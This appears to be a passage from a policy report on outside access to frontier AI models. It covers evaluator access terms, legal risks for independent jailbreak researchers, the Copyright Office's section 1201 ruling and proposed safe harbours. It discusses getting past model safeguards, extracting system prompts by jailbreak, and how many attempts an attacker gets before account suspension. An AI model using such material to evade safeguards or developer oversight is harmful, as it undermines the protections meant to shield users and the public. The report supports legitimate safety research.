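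A developer may restrict how its own researchers use its models simply by telling them. In December 2026, Chen reportedly told OpenAI's researchers to stop using its models on mathematics that could break encryption, because a breakthrough might "melt the internet". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* attributes this to an internal message seen by The Information, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. If the report is accurate, researchers could ask the models such questions until then, and the company was relying at least partly on them to obey the instruction.

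Outsiders rarely learn how well companies' rules on employee access work. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, companies share these rules only at AL3, the level that no outside evaluator of a closed model seems to have fully reached. METR's study of agents inside four companies addressed a related danger, but it mainly examined what the models might do rather than what employees might do with them. A developer that refuses outsiders a helpful-only model because they might misuse it is comparing them with its employees, whose use of the model the public can't examine.

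### The terms compared

Nearly all of this access depends on the developer's continuing consent. The agreements with government institutes are voluntary, and an evaluator whose access ends early can do little except say so, if its contract allows it. The main exception is Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets European authorities obtain access for their own evaluations.

| Group | Model version | Duration | Right to publish | Who can withdraw access |
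|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Often with reduced or removed safeguards; some models unreleased | Before and after release; no fixed period announced | No public terms; some testing may be classified | The developer, as the agreements are voluntary |
| UK AISI | Includes OpenAI models without public cyber guardrails | A week at most for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Publishes some results | The developer, as the arrangements are voluntary |
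| METR, under contract (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Final and "railfree" versions, with raw reasoning | No period announced | Only with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI |
| METR and Redwood Research, summer pilot | Mainly code, documents and staff | Three weeks | Broad summary; no independent disclosure of redactions | OpenAI |
| Apollo Research, embedded | Selected models and checkpoints; scope in dispute | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, which Apollo Research may discuss | OpenAI, which can also withhold information on agreed grounds |
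| Transluce, embedded | Selected public and unreleased models | Six weeks | Nothing about internal-only models | OpenAI |
| Vetted customers | Released models with some classifiers relaxed | As long as the developer approves them | No evaluation agreement | The developer |
| Developers' staff | Whatever the company allows, including helpful-only versions | As long as their work requires it | As the employer permits | The employer |

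## Researchers without an agreement: terms of service, law and safe harbour

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a released model and record what it does. Outside researchers have found many of the publicly known weaknesses in AI models this way. Unlike evaluators who work under an agreement, they don't need an invitation, but the developer can close their accounts and might be able to sue them.

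The rules that researchers without an agreement may be breaking are usually split between a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model, and terms of service, which make that list binding. A policy against asking for weapons instructions usually makes no clear exception for someone who asks only to see whether the model refuses.

### Seven companies' policies compared

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined how seven companies' published policies treated such researchers. The table gives the main results for each company's leading system in early 2024.

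| Company and system | Access to more than outputs | Legal protection for researchers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for enforcement | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Some token probabilities | Security research and some safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | No | None | Little or nothing | In part | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | No | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
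| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | None | Little or nothing | In part | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Downloadable parameters | Security research only | Little or nothing | No | No |
| Midjourney, Midjourney v6 | No | None | Little or nothing | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | No | No legal promise, but the policy allows stress testing | Little or nothing | No | No |

No company clearly protected research into every kind of output a model should not produce. The existing protections mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as one that lets an attacker into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher who followed the rules still could not be sure of protection.

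Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can check only one case. Midjourney repeatedly banned Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, while he was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing images. The company kept his subscription fees, and he opened more accounts to finish the project.

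Research that people decided against is harder to measure. Longpre et al. report, from informal discussions with colleagues, that some researchers choose milder subjects because they can't predict how a company will react. A talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, adds that some may fear hurting their chances of a job at these companies. Longpre et al. acknowledge that their sample is skewed because it leaves out people who were too worried to start. If this pattern is general, independent research is scarcest on the most dangerous subjects, where predictions about jailbroken models matter most.

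### Computer-misuse law and illegal content

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Serious violations are also crimes. A developer could argue that its terms of service set the limits of a customer's authorisation, and that a researcher who breaks them therefore breaks the law.

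That argument is weaker than it once was. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. But the court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

Longpre and colleagues call the legal risks "not theoretical", noting that security researchers have faced claims under the Act and that OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of hacking when the newspaper tested ChatGPT for a copyright lawsuit. Neither example involves an AI company suing someone over a safety test, so the risk may be smaller than researchers fear. That fear could still deter a university or a student who can't afford a lawsuit.

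In 2022, the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing. It also defines such research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a model giving advice on weapons may not count as one. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

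Some tests could be crimes even if the developer welcomes them. In some countries, a tester who knowingly gets an image model to produce sexual images of children commits an offence, whatever the purpose. A company can promise not to sue, but it can't waive criminal law. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, create legal protections for such testing.

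The UK government announced such a measure in November 2025, as an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce child-abuse images. An independent researcher who ran the same test without authorisation would still risk prosecution.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Copyright law is a separate problem because Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and security researchers already have one.

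In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters, including academics and an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council, asked the US Copyright Office to widen it to "trustworthiness" research, which would have included tests for harmful outputs. Opponents from the film and DVD industries argued that the wording was almost unlimited and could encourage piracy.

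The Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes the research as "valuable and likely noninfringing", but concludes that section 1201 probably doesn't prohibit it in the first place. The Office considered three barriers that researchers meet on commercial services:

- **Accounts.** A login system does control access to a work. But most district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid login details is not circumvention, even without the owner's permission. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban may be breaking a contract, but probably not section 1201.
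- **Rate limits.** These require users to slow down. They do not require a password or any other information before giving access, so they don't control access in the sense the law means.
- **Safeguards.** Refusal training and filters let through an almost unlimited variety of requests, so they don't control access to the software either. The Office saw no evidence that the model processes a jailbreak differently from any other prompt.

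The Office also doubted that an exemption would help, because it found that researchers' difficulties came from developers' control of their own services. A developer could still close an account after the law had changed. The Office quoted Longpre and colleagues' own statement that legal protection does not prevent suspensions. It also noted that supporters had not identified any research abandoned because of section 1201. In one study the supporters cited, researchers had cut back their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, but the reasons were rate limits and the risk of suspension.

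The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the request. It agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits, but thought that using a jailbreak to make a model reveal its system prompt would circumvent a technological measure. It also gave more weight than the Office did to academics' statements that fear of section 1201 had held back their work.

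The Librarian of Congress adopted the U.S. Copyright Office's advice in full, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Library of Congress's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) took effect on 28 October 2024 and applies for three years.

The refusal was only a partial defeat for researchers, because a researcher sued by a developer could cite the Office's reasoning in defence. The Office worried that granting the exemption would wrongly imply that similar research without an exemption was illegal. But its view rests on a thin record and concerns only one law, and a court could disagree, as NTIA did about system prompts.

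The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the first comments in the next round, which covers ten classes of new, expanded or contested exemptions. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and the resulting exemptions will run from October 2027. The Office also intends to recommend renewing the existing exemption for security research, along with all but one of the others. If supporters of an exemption for AI research try again, they will need evidence that section 1201 itself stopped somebody's work.

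NTIA has since suggested that the Office and the Librarian may lack the authority to fully resolve such problems, which would leave the matter to Congress. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) notes that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre also co-wrote the 2024 study.

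### What each side would promise

Because the law offers uncertain protection, Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research under the company's rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

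The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, and would reinstate those it had suspended by mistake. It would also offer an appeals process and an access programme with independent review of applications. It could not restrict research just because the results might be embarrassing.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed and promptly report what they found. They would normally keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would have to avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. Anyone who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

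If a company offered the legal protection without the technical one, a researcher might avoid a lawsuit but still lose the account needed to finish the study. The Copyright Office's findings suggest that the technical protection matters more for most researchers.

### Changes since 2024

Before the study was published, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. Several of them then launched an open letter through the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, asking other companies to do the same.

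A year later, progress was limited. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer that comprehensively protected outside evaluation.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) addresses what should happen after someone finds a flaw. It proposes standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. The shared system matters for jailbreaks because one that works on one company's model may also work on another's.

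Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, give researchers another reason to disclose them. In early 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta had bounties for security flaws. Bounties can also produce evidence about jailbroken models. Some of the attacks in Zhu and colleagues' experiments came from people whom Anthropic pays to report flaws. But companies choose which flaws they will pay for, so bounties don't help researchers who want to study something else.

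The most developed industry scheme is HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that companies can adopt. HackerOne (2026) introduced it in January 2026 to complement an older statement for security research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from terms of service and to support them if others sue. According to HackerOne, it covers testing for unintended outputs and for ways around safeguards, which older policies often left out.

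HackerOne's scheme also limits the discretion that Meta and Anthropic had reserved. A company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne refers them to best practices and standards, but it doesn't appoint anyone to settle the dispute.

HackerOne turns on the older safe harbour by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI one. Adopting it does not add any systems to the list that researchers may test, so a company could adopt it and still leave its most capable model off. The AI safe harbour also covers only systems that the company owns or controls. A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model could authorise tests of the chatbot, but the model developer's terms might still forbid them.

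HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't show that Anthropic has adopted the AI statement. When the scheme began, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI chose the members of its testing network and commissioned their work, although researchers could also apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy covered testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Anthropic asked researchers to notify it before revealing a flaw, but supported their right to publish once the two sides had agreed on timing.

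### Could people with bad intentions claim good faith?

Longpre and colleagues say that protection would depend on what people do, judged afterwards, rather than on what they say about themselves. This is their reply to the objection that a criminal could claim to be a researcher when a developer caught them asking for dangerous help. Someone who never reported a flaw, or who used an answer to hurt somebody, would have broken the conditions and so would not be protected. Criminal law would apply as before.

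This is a convincing defence of the legal safe harbour, because a promise not to sue does little for a criminal, whose main worry is the police.

Judging good faith afterwards works less well for the technical safe harbour, because suspending an account can stop an attacker before the harm is done. If a jailbreak works on 0.1 percent of attempts, an attacker suspended after 50 attempts has about a 5 percent chance of having succeeded, compared with 63 percent after 1,000. An attacker who is later found to have acted in bad faith still has any answer they copied.

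Longpre and colleagues therefore also propose independent review. In one version, universities or non-profits would approve researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's own API keys, and be answerable for any misuse. In the other, researchers would register their plans, and the company would check the register before deciding whether to suspend a flagged account. A researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide in about 30 days.

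Approval in advance deals better with the danger of unlimited attempts, but it brings back some of the selection that safe harbour was meant to avoid. One suggested test is whether the account holder is at a recognised research institution. Southen, the artist whose bans the paper describes, might have failed it. Companies could also accept only a few friendly institutions as partners. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and say more evidence is needed on whether the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse.

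A company could reduce the problem by protecting the researcher's account while leaving its classifiers on. The researcher could then keep testing with no easier access to harmful answers than other customers.

### Permission to test and access to an unrestricted model

People who call for better research access often ask both that researchers be able to test a released model without punishment and that they be able to use a version without safeguards. Safe harbour meets only the first demand. Longpre and colleagues limit their proposal to publicly released systems, and describe the technical safe harbour as a precondition for broader participation if companies choose to offer deeper access.

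A researcher with a safe harbour can measure how often a jailbreak gets past the safeguards and how good the resulting answers are, which is direct evidence about misuse of the released product. But without the unrestricted baseline that Nikolić and colleagues asked developers for, the researcher can't predict how good the answers would be under a jailbreak that degraded them less.

Outside researchers also find failures hard to interpret. When a commercial service returns no useful answer, a filter may have blocked the request, the model may have refused, or the website may have cut off the reply. Longpre and colleagues cite this as one reason rigorous testing needs deeper access than companies usually provide.

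Independent researchers can sometimes test what evaluators with unrestricted models can't. AISI was unable to verify GPT-5.5's final protections, but independent researchers could have attacked them through ordinary accounts as soon as the model was public. A safe harbour would have let them do so with less fear of losing their access.

Sharing a helpful-only model also risks misuse and leaks, whereas under a safe harbour researchers use the same product as every other customer. The main added danger is that a dishonest researcher gets more attempts before the company intervenes. A company can therefore have good reasons to refuse most outsiders a helpful-only model but little reason to threaten them for testing the model it sells.
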